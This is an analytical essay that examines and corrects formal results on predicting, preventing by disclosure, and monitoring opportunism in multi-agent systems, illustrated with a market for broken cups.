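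The mistake is in the second half of the proof, which treats the first condition as the whole knowledge asymmetry. Luo, Meyer and Knobbout (2017), in *Towards a Framework for Predicting Opportunism in Multi-agent Systems*, had stated the condition in words as the presence of knowledge asymmetry, which is correct if the asymmetry has all three parts. Spelling the condition out in terms of states introduced the gap, which remains in the 2020 summary.

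The theorem becomes true if we require two things of every state t that i considers possible. The action must promote v* and demote w* in t, and if t were the actual state, j would have to consider possible some state where the action does not do both. The seller does not meet this requirement at t3. The change also makes the original second condition unnecessary, because i always considers the actual state possible.

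A manager who uses the published conditions will never overlook an opportunistic sale, but she will also wrongly pick out sellers who are unsure whether the buyer knows. That may be an advantage when she is deciding where to inspect, because the seller in t1 is taking a chance on the buyer's ignorance and the buyer ends up with the same broken cup. The error would matter more if the manager used the conditions to decide whom to punish.

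### Conditions that rule opportunism out

Checking the theorem requires a lot of information about the agents. Luo points out that it is often enough to know that opportunism cannot occur in a given situation, since the manager then doesn't need to monitor it, and gives three conditions that rule out opportunism.

**Equal knowledge.** If i and j consider exactly the same states possible, there is no asymmetry for i to exploit. Another of Luo's results shows that whenever i's action is opportunistic, j considers possible at least one state that i has ruled out. The seller therefore cannot act opportunistically towards a buyer who knows everything the seller knows, even if the buyer knows more, such as how much money she has brought with her.

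**Equal value systems.** If i and j have the same list in the same order, then v* and w* are the same formula, and an action cannot make one formula both true and false. Two equally greedy traders can still cheat each other, because their value systems differ. A value is a statement about the world, and the language has no word for "I", so the seller's value is "the seller has the money" and the buyer's is "the buyer has the money". To share the seller's value system, the buyer would have to want the seller to have the money. The condition fits a team better, such as two branches of a firm that both care only about the firm's total profit. It is a formal counterpart of Williamson's remedy of bringing both parties into one firm, and holds only if the staff of both branches adopt the firm's aim as their own.

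How agents rank their values also matters. Suppose a man and a woman run a pottery together. Both value profit and a safe workshop, but he ranks profit first and she ranks safety first. Running the kiln overnight would raise profit but make the workshop unsafe. This promotes the value he cares about most and demotes the one she cares about most, so it can be opportunistic if he knows about the danger and she does not.

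Two different value systems are compatible with respect to a transition unless the transition promotes agent i's highest changed value and demotes agent j's. Luo's example is the sale to the buyer who wants the cup as an ornament.

Compatibility excludes opportunism by definition, since it is the absence of the gain and loss that opportunism requires. It is still useful because the manager can check it without finding out who knows what, but she has to check each transition separately. For example, the seller and the ornament buyer are compatible when he sells her the cup, but may not be when he packs it badly and chips the glaze.

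### How long a full check takes

Luo also gives an algorithm that checks a whole system for opportunism. It goes through the transitions one at a time, finds v* and w* for each, and checks for the knowledge asymmetry. If the asymmetry is present, it compares each possible result of the action with each possible result of every alternative. It reports opportunism if it reaches an opportunistic action that no alternative dominates.

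The running time grows at most in proportion to nmk², where n is the number of transitions, m is the largest number of actions available in any state, and k is the largest number of states that an agent cannot tell apart. The figures below assume five actions in every state and a computer that does a billion steps a second. In the second and third columns, the agent can observe only half of the facts.

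| | 1,000 states, k = 10 | 20 yes-or-no facts | 30 yes-or-no facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 1,000 | 1.05 million | 1.07 billion |
| Transitions (n) | 5,000 | 5.2 million | 5.4 billion |
| Indistinguishable states (k) | 10 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Steps (nmk²) | 2.5 million | 27 trillion | 29 billion billion |
| Time | 0.0025 seconds | 7.6 hours | about 900 years |

Luo is right that the algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the model, but every new fact doubles the number of states. Even a small market with ten cups and ten buyers needs twenty facts to record whether each cup is broken and whether each buyer has inspected theirs.

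The algorithm also makes unnecessary comparisons. Because an agent can rank any two states, the algorithm can just compare the best possible result of one action with the worst possible result of the other, which takes about 2k steps instead of k². The repaired knowledge condition adds at most k² steps per transition, so it stays within the published bound. With both changes, the example with 20 facts takes about an hour and a half.

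The O(nmk²) bound covers only one ordered pair of agents, and a market of 100 agents has 9,900 such pairs. It also excludes the time needed to evaluate the values. The algorithm looks up whether a formula is true in the list of facts attached to each state, but that list contains only basic facts, and a value may be a complex formula about knowledge or future options. We therefore have to work out beforehand where each value is true. Standard methods start with the smallest parts of a formula and go through the model once for each part, so the time depends on the length of the formulas. It also depends on the number of values, because the algorithm has to go down the list of values to find the highest one that changes. The problem is still polynomial when we count all this.

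### Rational choices that turn out badly

Luo also claims that if doing nothing is not a rational alternative for an agent, then every rational alternative takes him to a state he prefers to the present one. This can be false when the agent is unsure of the actual state.

Suppose a trader has three values, in rising order of importance: having his savings, having earned a day's wage and having a fortune. He now has only his savings. He can do nothing, work for the day, or bet his savings on a horse. In state r1 the horse will lose and in state r2 it will win, and he cannot tell which state he is in. The numbers come from the same binary scheme as before.

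| Action | Result in r1 | Result in r2 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | savings (1) | savings (1) |
| Work | savings and wage (3) | savings and wage (3) |
| Bet | nothing (0) | savings and fortune (5) |

Working dominates doing nothing. Neither working nor betting dominates the other, because a bet could win him a fortune, which is better than a wage, or lose him everything. His rational alternatives are therefore working and betting. If the actual state is r1, betting leaves him worse off than he is now, which contradicts the proposition. In the version by Luo and colleagues, the proposition is only that no rational alternative would leave him worse off, and the example refutes that as well.

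Luo's proof wrongly assumes that doing nothing dominates any action that harms the agent in the actual state. Dominance depends on all the states the agent considers possible, and in r2 the bet pays off. A weaker result does hold. If doing nothing is not a rational alternative, then at least one rational alternative is certain to improve matters, and each of the others would improve them in at least one state the agent considers possible. In that case, some undominated action, such as working in this example, dominates doing nothing, so all its possible results are better than the present. Any other rational alternative must have a possible result at least as good as one of these.

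The original proposition is correct for an agent who knows exactly which state he is in, as the seller in the basic cup example does. But a seller who knows everything about his cup may still not know other things, such as whether anyone is watching him.

### Inspectors, weights and repeated dealings

Suppose a seller ranks keeping his trading licence above money. If he sells the broken cup while an inspector is watching, he gets the money but loses the licence. If no inspector is watching, he gets the money and keeps the licence. He cannot tell whether an inspector is watching. Selling might give him the best result or the worst one, so selling and keeping the cup are both rational alternatives.

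Because the model has no probabilities, it gives the same answer whether the chance of an inspector is one in a thousand or 999 in a thousand. A manager deciding how many inspectors to hire needs to know how that chance affects opportunism.

The definition also has a strange consequence here, since whether the sale is opportunistic depends on whether the manager has posted an inspector whom the seller cannot see. Without an inspector, the most important value that the sale changes is money, which the seller knows he will gain, so the sale is opportunistic. With one, it is the licence, which he loses, so the sale is not opportunistic. Yet the seller has the same knowledge and makes the same choice in both cases, and the outcome for the buyer is the same. One way to avoid this would be to require that the seller know he will be better off overall, but then no seller who takes a risk would count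 as opportunistic.

*Opportunistic Synthesis in Reactive Games under Information Asymmetry* (2019) gives a quantitative treatment of exploiting an information gap. A robot plays against an adversary who has a mistaken view of the game and sometimes believes that it is losing when it is not. The robot receives a payoff of r1 for completing one task and r2 for another. If it knows which strategies the adversary uses when it believes it is winning and when it believes it is losing, its problem becomes a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice with probabilistic outcomes. Solving that process gives the robot an optimal strategy, whereas Luo's method gives a set of actions that are not ruled out. However, the robot must already know how its opponent will play. A manager rarely knows that much about her sellers, though she may well be able to estimate how often they meet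 an inspector.

Numbers would also make it possible to give each value a weight and add up the changes, an alternative Luo considers. Under strict priority, a more important value outweighs any number of lesser ones. In the example with u, v and w, weights of 1, 2 and 3 would make a1 and a2 equally good, so both would be rational. Luo keeps strict priority because opportunists are supposed to ignore other people's interests, not just give them less weight.

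This reason is not convincing. The seller with a sound cup in stock ranked the buyer's interest last, but her interest still determined which cup he sold, because he could earn the same money either way. To represent a seller who ignores her interest, we have to leave it off his list, and we can do that with weights too. Weights can also reproduce strict priority, since with the binary weights of 1, 2 and 4 the agent ranks all the states as before. Luo's other argument for strict priority, that people cannot put a number on everything they care about, is better. A manager may be able to find out that a seller cares more about his licence than about money, but not how much more.

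The choice between strict priority and weights affects how she can deter him. Luo concludes that opportunism stops being attractive only if it demotes the most important value it changes. Under strict priority, a penalty therefore has to affect something the seller ranks above his gain. If he puts money first, public criticism, a worse stall and a longer wait for his permit will not stop him even when combined, though they might if his values are weighted.

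Luo also assumes that agents make a single decision and don't look further ahead, so the model can represent a seller's hope that his customers will come back only indirectly, through values about future options. For example, a seller might value "I can sell her another cup tomorrow", and a sale that drives her away would demote that value. But the modeller then has to decide in advance what a good reputation makes possible, and the model does not represent how a seller earns or loses one. Luo and colleagues leave reputation, warranties and contracts to future work.

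The last assumption is that all the agents know one another's value systems and know that the others know them. Luo and colleagues introduced it to keep the model simple. One defence is that values change less than beliefs or desires and differ less between agents. The assumption is plausible for a stallholder who sees what his customers do with their cups, but much less so for an online seller who does not know what a stranger wants the cup for. The model cannot represent this seller's doubt, because each agent has the same list of values in every state. Representing it would require states that differ in what the buyer wants. The manager usually knows even less, since she has to guess the values of both the seller and the buyer.

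## Removing opportunism by disclosing information

A seller's opportunism depends on the buyer knowing less than the seller, so a manager who cannot watch every stall might instead tell buyers what the sellers know. Luo and colleagues analysed this remedy in their 2018 paper on eliminating opportunism. They assume that the manager does not know exactly what each buyer cares about, and that some facts, such as what the seller paid for a cup, should stay private. The manager must therefore tell the buyer something that reveals the harm without revealing the private facts.

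### How telling someone a fact changes the model

Dynamic epistemic logic extends the logic of knowledge with operations that change a possible-worlds model when agents receive information. *Playing cards with Hintikka* (Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kooi, 2005) introduces the subject through players holding cards. Suppose Anne, Bill and Cath each hold one of three cards, coloured red, white and blue. There are six possible deals, and each player considers two of them possible after looking at their own card. If Anne announces that she does not have the blue card, everybody can discard the two deals in which she has it. If she instead shows her card to Bill while Cath watches but cannot see which card it is, Bill knows the whole deal. Cath still considers two deals possible, but she knows that Bill knows the actual one.

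A revealing update works like showing the card to Bill. Luo and colleagues write reveal(ξ)_j for telling agent j whether the formula ξ is true. The update keeps every state and action, and removes j's links between states where ξ is true and states where it is false:

```
s K'_j t   if and only if   s K_j t, and ξ has the same truth value in s and t
```

The formula [reveal(ξ)_j]ψ means that ψ is true after this change. In the cup example, the manager tells the buyer whether the cup is broken.

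| State | Buyer considers possible before | Buyer considers possible after |
|---|---|---|
| s1: broken cup, not yet sold | s1, s2 | s1 |
| s2: sound cup, not yet sold | s1, s2 | s2 |
| s3: buyer owns a broken cup | s3, s4 | s3 |
| s4: buyer owns a sound cup | s3, s4 | s4 |

In s1 the buyer knows that the cup is broken. She already knew how buying a broken cup would affect her and the seller, so she now knows that he would gain and she would lose. The knowledge asymmetry is gone, so the sale is no longer opportunistic.

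The update also applies to future states, so agents can learn something new from being told what they already know. Suppose the manager tells the buyer whether she owns a broken cup. Before the sale she knows she doesn't, so she should learn nothing. But the statement is true in s3 and false in s4, so the update removes the link between those two states. In the model, agents learn nothing from the sale itself, so a buyer who can tell s3 from s4 must already have been able to tell s1 from s2. Luo and colleagues restore consistency by removing further links, but they don't define this step formally. Here they would have to remove the link between s1 and s2, and the buyer would learn about the crack. To avoid this, we can remove links between present states first and then carry the change forward to the states that result from them. The examples below use this version.

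### A single test for a suitable disclosure

Let φ be the statement that the action promotes i's most important changed value and demotes j's (in short, i gains and j loses). The manager can remove the opportunism by telling j that ξ is true if j already knows that ξ implies φ, because she can then infer φ. If ξ is false and the manager tells her so, she has to know that ¬ξ implies φ.

A privacy norm has the form Knowasym(i, j, γ), so it requires a knowledge asymmetry about the private fact γ. According to Luo and colleagues, telling j that ξ is true respects the norm if she does not know that ξ implies γ. The manager therefore needs a ξ that meets both conditions:

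```
if ξ is true:    K_j(ξ → φ)  ∧  ¬K_j(ξ → γ)
if ξ is false:   K_j(¬ξ → φ)  ∧  ¬K_j(¬ξ → γ)
```

The paper does not explain how to find such a formula, but there is no need to search. One exists exactly when j does not already know that φ implies γ:

```
¬K_j(φ → γ)
```

If j does not know that φ implies γ, the manager can reveal φ itself, since φ is true and j knows that φ implies φ. If j does know that φ implies γ, then whenever she knows that some true ξ implies φ, she also knows that ξ implies γ, so telling her ξ reveals γ. The same reasoning applies to ¬ξ when ξ is false. The manager therefore only has to check whether j considers it possible that φ is true and γ is false.

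For example, suppose the seller paid 2 for the broken cup and wants to keep this private. The buyer knows that the seller paid either 2 or 6.

| State | Cup | Seller paid | φ: seller gains, buyer loses | γ: seller paid 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 (actual) | broken | 2 | true | true |
| u2 | broken | 6 | true | false |
| u3 | sound | 2 | false | true |
| u4 | sound | 6 | false | false |

If the buyer considers all four states possible, the test passes because of u2. Once the manager reveals φ, the buyer considers only u1 and u2 possible, so she knows about the harm but not what the seller paid.

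Now suppose the buyer knows that the wholesaler sells every cracked cup for 2. She has already ruled out u2, and no other state makes φ true and γ false, so the test fails. Anything that convinces her she would lose from the sale also reveals what the seller paid. The manager has to give up either the disclosure or the privacy norm. Luo and colleagues suggest dropping the norm, while Luo's thesis offers fines as an alternative to disclosure.

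By the same test, two steps in the paper's discussion also need correcting. Luo and colleagues conclude that if j knows that ξ implies γ, no disclosure can both remove the opportunism and respect the norm, but j's knowledge rules out only the disclosure of that ξ. An inspection report that lists both the crack and the wholesale price would reveal the price, but a note about the crack might not. They also argue that the buyer does not know that "broken" implies the original price, because the implication does not hold throughout the model. But she may know it if she has already ruled out the exceptions, as the buyer who knows the wholesaler's pricing has.

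Sometimes the conflict with privacy comes from the definition of opportunism. Suppose the seller cares about making a profit, and whether he makes one is private. Then φ implies γ by its meaning, and the test fails. Yet the manager could protect the buyer by telling her about the crack, without revealing whether the seller makes a profit. This does not count as a solution under the definition because, as in the example of the bully, someone counts as ignorant even if she is unaware only of the other's gain.

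### Secrets that people can work out

To apply the test, the manager needs to know what the buyer can infer, which is easy to misjudge. Van der Hoek, Iliev and Wooldridge (2012), in *A Logic of Revelation and Concealment*, give each agent a set of yes-or-no facts that it can see, and study actions that add facts to this set or remove them. In one of their examples, committee members a, b and c elect a chair from among themselves. Anyone with two votes wins, and otherwise c, the current chair, stays in office. c sees all the votes and declares the winner, and then the others' votes are hidden from c again.

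The paper claims that the chair never knows afterwards how a voted, but a chair who understands the rules can sometimes work it out from the result, just as the buyer could work out the price from the crack. Suppose that a and b vote for b, while c votes for a. The chair remembers that b won and that c's own vote went to a. Since b needed two votes, both a and b must have voted for b.

The privacy condition of Luo and colleagues has a different gap. It ensures that the buyer does not learn γ, but the norm also requires the seller to know that she has not learned it. Suppose the manager tosses a coin and sends the buyer a note if it lands heads and the seller paid 2. The coin lands tails, so the buyer receives no note and still does not know what the seller paid. The paper's condition holds, but the norm is violated because the seller did not see the coin and cannot rule out that the buyer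 knows. The published theorem on predicting opportunism left out the same part of the knowledge asymmetry.

We can repair the condition by requiring it to hold in every state the seller considers possible. If the manager reveals φ, the corrected test is K_i ¬K_j(φ → γ), which means the seller must know that the buyer cannot infer the secret from φ. A seller who is unsure whether the buyer has read the wholesaler's price list does not know this, even if the buyer has never seen the list.

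### Protecting buyers with unknown values

Luo and colleagues call their overall aim non-opportunistic implementation. A disclosure achieves it if, afterwards, none of the seller's rational alternatives is opportunistic:

```
(rational alternatives of i)  ∩  (opportunistic actions of i towards j)  =  ∅
```

In the notation of mechanism design, this means the predicted actions g are a subset of the desirable actions f, which are all the seller's available actions except the opportunistic ones. The manager need not disclose anything about an opportunistic action the seller would never choose, such as selling a broken cup when he would rather sell a sound one at the same price.

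The condition must hold whatever the two agents value. Luo and colleagues give the example of a buyer who may care about either a cup's use or its appearance. The manager could send her a 3D scan, which covers both.

But telling a buyer more makes it harder to keep a secret. Suppose the cup has a crack, which matters to someone who wants to drink from it, and a faded glaze, which matters to someone who wants an ornament. The wholesaler charges either 2 or 6 for a cracked cup, and either 2 or 6 for a faded one, but always 2 for a cup with both faults. The manager could tell a buyer about either fault alone without revealing what the seller paid. Because she does not know which fault matters to this buyer, she reports both, and the buyer can work out that the seller paid 2.

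If φ₁ describes the harm to the first kind of buyer and φ₂ the harm to the second, the test becomes ¬K_j((φ₁ ∧ φ₂) → γ). Each new value system can add another statement to the left of the arrow, which can only make the test harder to pass. Luo and colleagues accept that their approach becomes difficult when there are many possible value systems, and that designers have to consider this before adopting privacy norms.

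One way to avoid the problem is to let each buyer choose one report, on either the crack or the glaze. A buyer who wants a drinking cup asks about the crack and learns what she needs, while the price stays private unless buyers share what they learn. The manager then does not have to guess what the buyer values.

### Preventing the harm or only renaming it

Luo and colleagues prove that telling the buyer a fact leaves the seller's rational alternatives unchanged and never adds to his opportunistic actions. In terms of mechanism design, a disclosure enlarges what counts as desirable (f) without changing how people behave (g). Designers usually do the opposite, keeping f fixed and changing g.

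Selling the broken cup is the only rational alternative for a seller who cares only about money, both before and after the disclosure. The model therefore still predicts that he will sell it and that the buyer will own a broken cup. The only difference is that the sale no longer counts as opportunistic.

Luo and colleagues reply that selling and buying are a single joint action, so an informed buyer can either refuse the deal or accept it knowingly. Her consent does make a moral difference, but the model contains no action by which she could refuse. We can add one by having the seller make an offer that she may accept or decline. Suppose she cares first about not owning a broken cup and second about owning one that she can drink from. In binary notation, with the more important value first, her results are:

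| Buyer's choice | Cup is broken | Cup is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 00 | 11 |
| Decline | 10 | 10 |

Without the disclosure, neither choice dominates the other. If the manager tells the buyer the cup is broken, declining dominates accepting, and the harm does not occur. If the manager tells her it is sound, accepting dominates. The disclosure protects buyers from broken cups and helps honest sellers, whose customers no longer have a reason to hesitate.

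The paper also mentions a buyer who takes the broken cup because it is his only choice. This example fits poorly with the ordered values. In this model, an action harms an agent only if the agent prefers the state before it. A buyer who knows exactly what the purchase will do, and can leave things as they are, therefore has no reason to make a purchase that harms him. If he buys anyway, the cup must give him something he values more. Disclosure fails to protect people who cannot refuse, such as a tenant whose landlord announces that he will soon turn off the heating.

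A disclosure can even remove opportunism, by the paper's definition, while the buyer remains ignorant. Suppose the manager secretly checks some of the cups and warns the buyer if any of those are cracked. The manager does not check this cup, so the buyer receives no warning and still does not know that it is broken. But the seller can no longer be sure that the buyer is ignorant, because for all he knows she has been warned. His knowledge of her ignorance is part of the knowledge asymmetry, so without it the sale is not opportunistic, although the buyer still goes home with a broken cup. The earlier condition on ξ avoids this result because it requires the buyer to learn φ.

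The manager could get a similar result by keeping the seller ignorant. In the logic of van der Hoek and colleagues, she would conceal the condition of the cups from him, for example by having them delivered in sealed boxes. He could not exploit knowledge he did not have, but his customers would still receive the broken cups. If she wants to protect buyers, she has to check that they know about the harm and are free to refuse.

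### Values that concern knowledge

The two disclosure results are correct as long as the agents' values concern only facts about cups and money. But the paper also allows values about what somebody knows, and with such values both results can fail.

Suppose a seller cares most that the buyer not know she owns a broken cup, because he hates complaints, and cares second about money. Keeping the cup satisfies only the first value (10), while selling it to an uninformed buyer satisfies both (11), so he sells. If the manager tells the buyer about the crack, selling satisfies only the second value (01), so he keeps the cup. His rational alternatives have changed although his own knowledge of the cup has not. The paper's proof misses this case because it covers only what the seller knows, not whether his values depend on what the buyer knows. The failure is good for the manager here, since the disclosure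 changes what the seller does.

Disclosure can also create opportunism. Suppose a collector has left a cup with a dealer. Her only value is to have an unbroken cup that she knows was made by a famous potter. He did make this cup, but she does not know it yet. The dealer can rent the cup to a film crew, and he knows that they will smash it in a scene, but she does not. Her value is already false, so renting out the cup would not demote it and would not be opportunistic. Then the manager tells her who made the cup. Her value becomes true, and renting out the cup would make it false again. She still does not know about the scene, so renting out the cup would now be opportunistic.

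Values about knowledge also complicate the advice to reveal φ itself. Luo and colleagues state that when the system reveals a true formula to an agent, the agent then knows it. This is wrong for a statement such as "the cup is broken and you do not know it", which becomes false when the buyer hears it. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch (2008), in *Coalitions and Announcements*, connect such statements with the logician Fitch's observation that if some truth is unknown, then not every truth can become known, because nobody can know both that p is true and that they do not know it. The manager can safely rely on the single test when neither φ nor γ depends on what the buyer knows.

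### Sellers who disclose of their own accord

Economists have found conditions under which the manager does not need to disclose anything. Sanford Grossman and, independently, Milgrom (1981) in *Good News and Bad News* showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may have to reveal it. Suppose every owner in Akerlof's used-car example, where cars are worth 1,200, 2,400 or 3,600 to buyers, can get a free certificate that nobody can forge.

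1. Without certificates, a buyer would pay at most 2,400, the average value. Owners of good cars can get up to 3,600 by showing theirs, so they do.
2. A car without a certificate is now either poor or fair, and worth 1,800 on average. Owners of fair cars can get up to 2,400 by showing their certificates, so they do too.
3. Only poor cars are left without certificates, and buyers pay at most 1,200 for them.

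All the cars sell, and the market recovers the full gain of 1,200 for each set of three. The buyer treats silence as evidence of poor quality, whereas in the possible-worlds model of Luo and colleagues, her knowledge changes only when the system gives her information.

The argument requires that buyers know the sellers are informed, that certificates cost nothing, and that buyers agree on which goods are better. If some buyers want a thin, elegant cup and others a thick, sturdy one, a seller who doesn't mention the thickness may not be hiding anything bad, so buyers can infer much less from the silence. Unknown value systems are therefore a problem for voluntary disclosure as well as for the manager.

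In practice, the highest-quality sellers are not always the first to disclose. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes a study by Luca and Smith, who found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. In another study, Bederson and colleagues found that the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while somewhat lower-rated ones did so to stand out from those below them. This may be because customers already trust the best sellers, and advertising their ratings would only make them look anxious. A buyer who always took nondisclosure as a sign of low quality would misjudge these sellers.

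### Who designs the test

The manager in Luo and colleagues' model wants to protect the buyer, but a seller who could design the disclosure would choose differently. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow study a sender who chooses how to investigate a question and must then report the result honestly. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, and the judge initially believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no investigation she always acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts 30 per cent of the time.

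The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three sevenths of the innocent. It incriminates a defendant with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

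The same reasoning applies to the buyer. A sound cup is worth 15 to her, so she will pay 10 for a cup only if the probability that it is sound is at least two thirds. Suppose that half of all cups are sound, and that the seller chooses a test before he knows the condition of any particular cup.

| Test | Cups she buys | Broken share of the cups she buys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Perfect | 50% | 0% |
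| Passes every sound cup and half of the broken ones | 75% | one third |

The seller does best with the third test. A cup that passes is sound with probability two thirds, so the buyer's average gain from buying it is 15 × 2/3 − 10 = 0. She is just willing to buy it, but the information does her no good. The possible-worlds model cannot show what is wrong with this test, because after a pass she still considers both a sound and a broken cup possible, as she would after a test that passed only one broken cup in a thousand.

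### How much a secret can leak

Probabilities matter for privacy too, since a privacy norm forbids the buyer only from knowing the secret. Suppose that 100 of a market's 200 cups cost their sellers 2 and the other 100 cost 6. Of the cheap cups, 80 are cracked, and of the expensive ones, 20. When a buyer learns that her cup is cracked, the probability she should assign to the seller having paid 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.8. She still does not know what he paid, so she has not violated the norm, but the seller may feel that she has learned most of his secret.

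*Private Private Information* (2021) sets a stricter standard by requiring a disclosure to be statistically independent of the sensitive fact. Its example is a recommender who wants to tell an employer as much as possible about an applicant's qualification without revealing anything about a sensitive attribute. The more closely the two are correlated, the less the recommender can say. In the market, the manager would have to send warnings equally often for cheap and expensive cups. If she never gives a false warning, she can warn the buyers of at most 20 cups in each group, which leaves 60 of the 100 cracked cups without a warning. To warn the buyers of all 100, she must also send false warnings about 60 sound cups.

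A disclosure can meet this standard and still be useful when there are several private facts. *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare* (2026) considers a platform that publishes information about buyers before a seller sets his terms. The information must be independent of how much each individual buyer values the goods. Suppose there are two buyers, each equally likely to be keen or indifferent regardless of the other. If the platform tells the seller only whether they are alike, he learns something about the pair but nothing about either buyer alone. Each buyer can also reject the seller's terms, an option that the model of Luo and colleagues does not include.

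*Private Private Information* allows no leak about the private fact, whereas *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (2025) studies disclosures that may reveal a limited amount about it. In the example of the 200 cups, suppose the sellers let a warning raise the probability that a cup is cheap from one half to two thirds. The manager can then warn the buyers of 40 cracked cheap cups and all 20 cracked expensive ones. This protects 60 buyers instead of 40, with no false warnings.

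## Detecting opportunism when actions cannot be seen

If disclosure would reveal too much, the manager can forbid the sale of broken cups instead. She then has to find out who sells them anyway, though she is rarely at the stall to see it. She may know only that the seller had a cup in the morning and a customer has it in the evening. Luo studies what a monitor can infer from such facts. The monitor, which may be a person or a device, can check what is true before and after an action but cannot observe the action or anyone's thoughts.

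### A definition that a monitor can apply

For monitoring, Luo drops knowledge and intention from the full definition and calls an action opportunistic if it violates a norm and promotes the value of the agent who performs it. A norm η is a set of forbidden transitions. If s(a) is the state that results from action a in state s, then:

```
Opportunism(η, a) holds at s   if and only if
    the transition from s to s(a) by a is in η,  and
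    p is false at s and true at s(a)
```

Here p is the fact by which the agent compares the two states, such as "the seller has the money". The definition no longer mentions a victim. In *Towards a Framework for Detecting Opportunism in Multi-Agent Systems*, Luo, Meyer and Knobbout argue that opportunism demotes what a society values, which is why most societies have norms against it. The monitor still has to know what the agent cares about, and Luo concedes that the value system remains a black box in this model.

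Luo writes norms in three forms:

| Form | What it forbids | Luo's example |
|---|---|---|
| η(φ, ψ) | Bringing about ψ by any action when φ is true | Keeping a light on while everybody is asleep |
| η(φ, a) | Doing a when φ is true | Smoking in a non-smoking area |
| η(φ, a, ψ) | Doing a when φ is true, with the result ψ | In China, buying a house on a mortgage when you already own one |

### Checking states

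Luo defines a state monitor in the same way as an agent's knowledge. The monitor detects φ when φ is true at every state it cannot rule out, so whatever it detects is true.

The first form of norm is the easiest to monitor because the monitor only has to check that φ is true beforehand and ψ afterwards, whichever action took place. Luo also requires φ to imply that the agent's value is unsatisfied and ψ to imply that it is satisfied, so that any violation promotes that value. The thesis concludes that detection is then sound (every action the monitor flags is opportunistic) and complete (it flags every opportunistic action).

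The definition of a state monitor guarantees only soundness. Suppose a norm forbids going from a state in which the seller has not been paid to one in which he has the money and the buyer owns a broken cup. A monitor that can track who has the cup and the money but cannot detect cracks will miss every violation, because the sale of an intact cup looks the same. Luo avoids this by assuming that monitors can verify the properties of states perfectly, so in the cup market the manager can see the crack that the buyer missed.

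### Working out which action took place

If the norm names an action, the monitor has to identify it by its traces. Luo describes each action by one or more pairs, each consisting of a precondition and the effect that the action has when that precondition is true. Dropping a glass, for example, has the precondition that someone is holding it and the effect that it is broken. To test whether an unseen action a′ was the forbidden action a, the monitor takes a pair ⟨pre, eff⟩ of a and checks:

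```
before a′:   φ and pre are true
after a′:    eff is true
```

The effect must again imply that the agent's value is satisfied, and φ and the precondition together must imply that it was not.

Suppose the market allows a seller to sell a broken cup only if he shows the buyer the crack first. The norm therefore forbids selling a broken cup silently. This monitor can see cracks. In the morning it finds a broken cup on the stall and an empty cash box. In the evening the buyer has the cup and the price is in the box. Luo assumes that a single action causes each transition, so the monitor can go through the candidates:

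| Possible action | Does it fit the two states? |
|---|---|
| Keep the cup | No, the buyer has it |
| Give the cup away | No, the cash box would be empty |
| Sell a sound cup | No, the cup was broken |
| Show the crack, then sell the broken cup | Yes |
| Sell the broken cup silently | Yes |

The last two actions have the same precondition and the same effect on the cup and the money. The test checks only for the traces of a silent sale, so the monitor flags the seller in either case, even if the seller was honest. This problem gets worse as the precondition and effect become less specific. If both were always true, the monitor would flag every action anyone took while φ was true.

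In Luo's example, a monitor checks only whether the cup has passed from seller to buyer, so it cannot distinguish a sale from a gift. The definition of opportunism already deals with this case, because a monitor that has to establish that the seller's value was promoted will check for payment. It is harder to distinguish a sale to a buyer who knows about the crack from a sale to one who doesn't, because the only difference is the buyer's knowledge, which is what makes one of the sales opportunistic. The manager could instead change the rules so that the two sales leave different traces, for example by requiring the buyer to sign a note that describes the crack.

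According to Luo, detection for a norm of the second form is sound and complete exactly when no other action possible where φ is true has the same pair. For the third form, the monitor only has to rule out other actions that lead to ψ, so a more specific norm can be easier to monitor accurately.

This condition is not enough if the forbidden action has several pairs. Suppose that silently selling a broken cup puts money in the cash box when the buyer has cash, and in the seller's bank account when she pays by card. Even if no other action has the first pair, a monitor that checks only the cash box will miss every card sale. The monitor has to check all of the forbidden action's pairs.

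### Missed violations and false accusations

Luo cites earlier work on monitors that can make mistakes. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) studies monitors that observe whole runs, meaning complete histories of a system. For each run, a monitor returns the set of runs that might have taken place, given what it observed. The monitor is correct if this set always includes the actual run, and ideal if the set never includes any other run. A noisy camera that records events that never happened is incorrect. A camera pointed at a wall can be correct because it rules nothing out, but it is useless. Luo calls the monitors in the thesis correct, but the completeness results require them to be close to ideal, at least for the facts that the norm mentions.

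Bulling and colleagues also use a different standard of proof, under which their monitor detects a violation only if every run in the set violates the norm. If only some do, it reports neither violation nor compliance. A correct monitor of this kind never flags anyone wrongly, but it can miss violations. It would report neither result for the seller of the broken cup, whereas Luo's monitor would flag him. If half of all sellers of broken cups show the crack first, half of those whom Luo's monitor flags have done nothing wrong. That may be acceptable if the manager only wants to know whom to question, but not if she penalises sellers without questioning them.

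A monitor can sometimes meet the stricter standard without identifying the action. If the market banned both silent sales and sales with a false assurance, a monitor that could not tell which of the two had occurred could still be sure of a violation. Criado and Such, in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, call such a violation "discovered", as opposed to "identified". They also use later observations to reconstruct unseen actions. In their example, robots move between offices, a norm forbids moving into an occupied office, and cameras cover only some of the corridors. One robot starts in office e, and a camera next records it leaving office a. It must have moved from e to a in between, which broke the norm because a was occupied when it set off.

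Several weak monitors can also be enough when combined. Bulling and colleagues combine monitors by keeping only the runs that none of them rules out. If one inspector can see cracks and another can see signed notes, neither can prove alone that a seller sold a broken cup without a note, but together they can. Checking whether a combination suffices for a given norm is PSPACE-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for all large systems.

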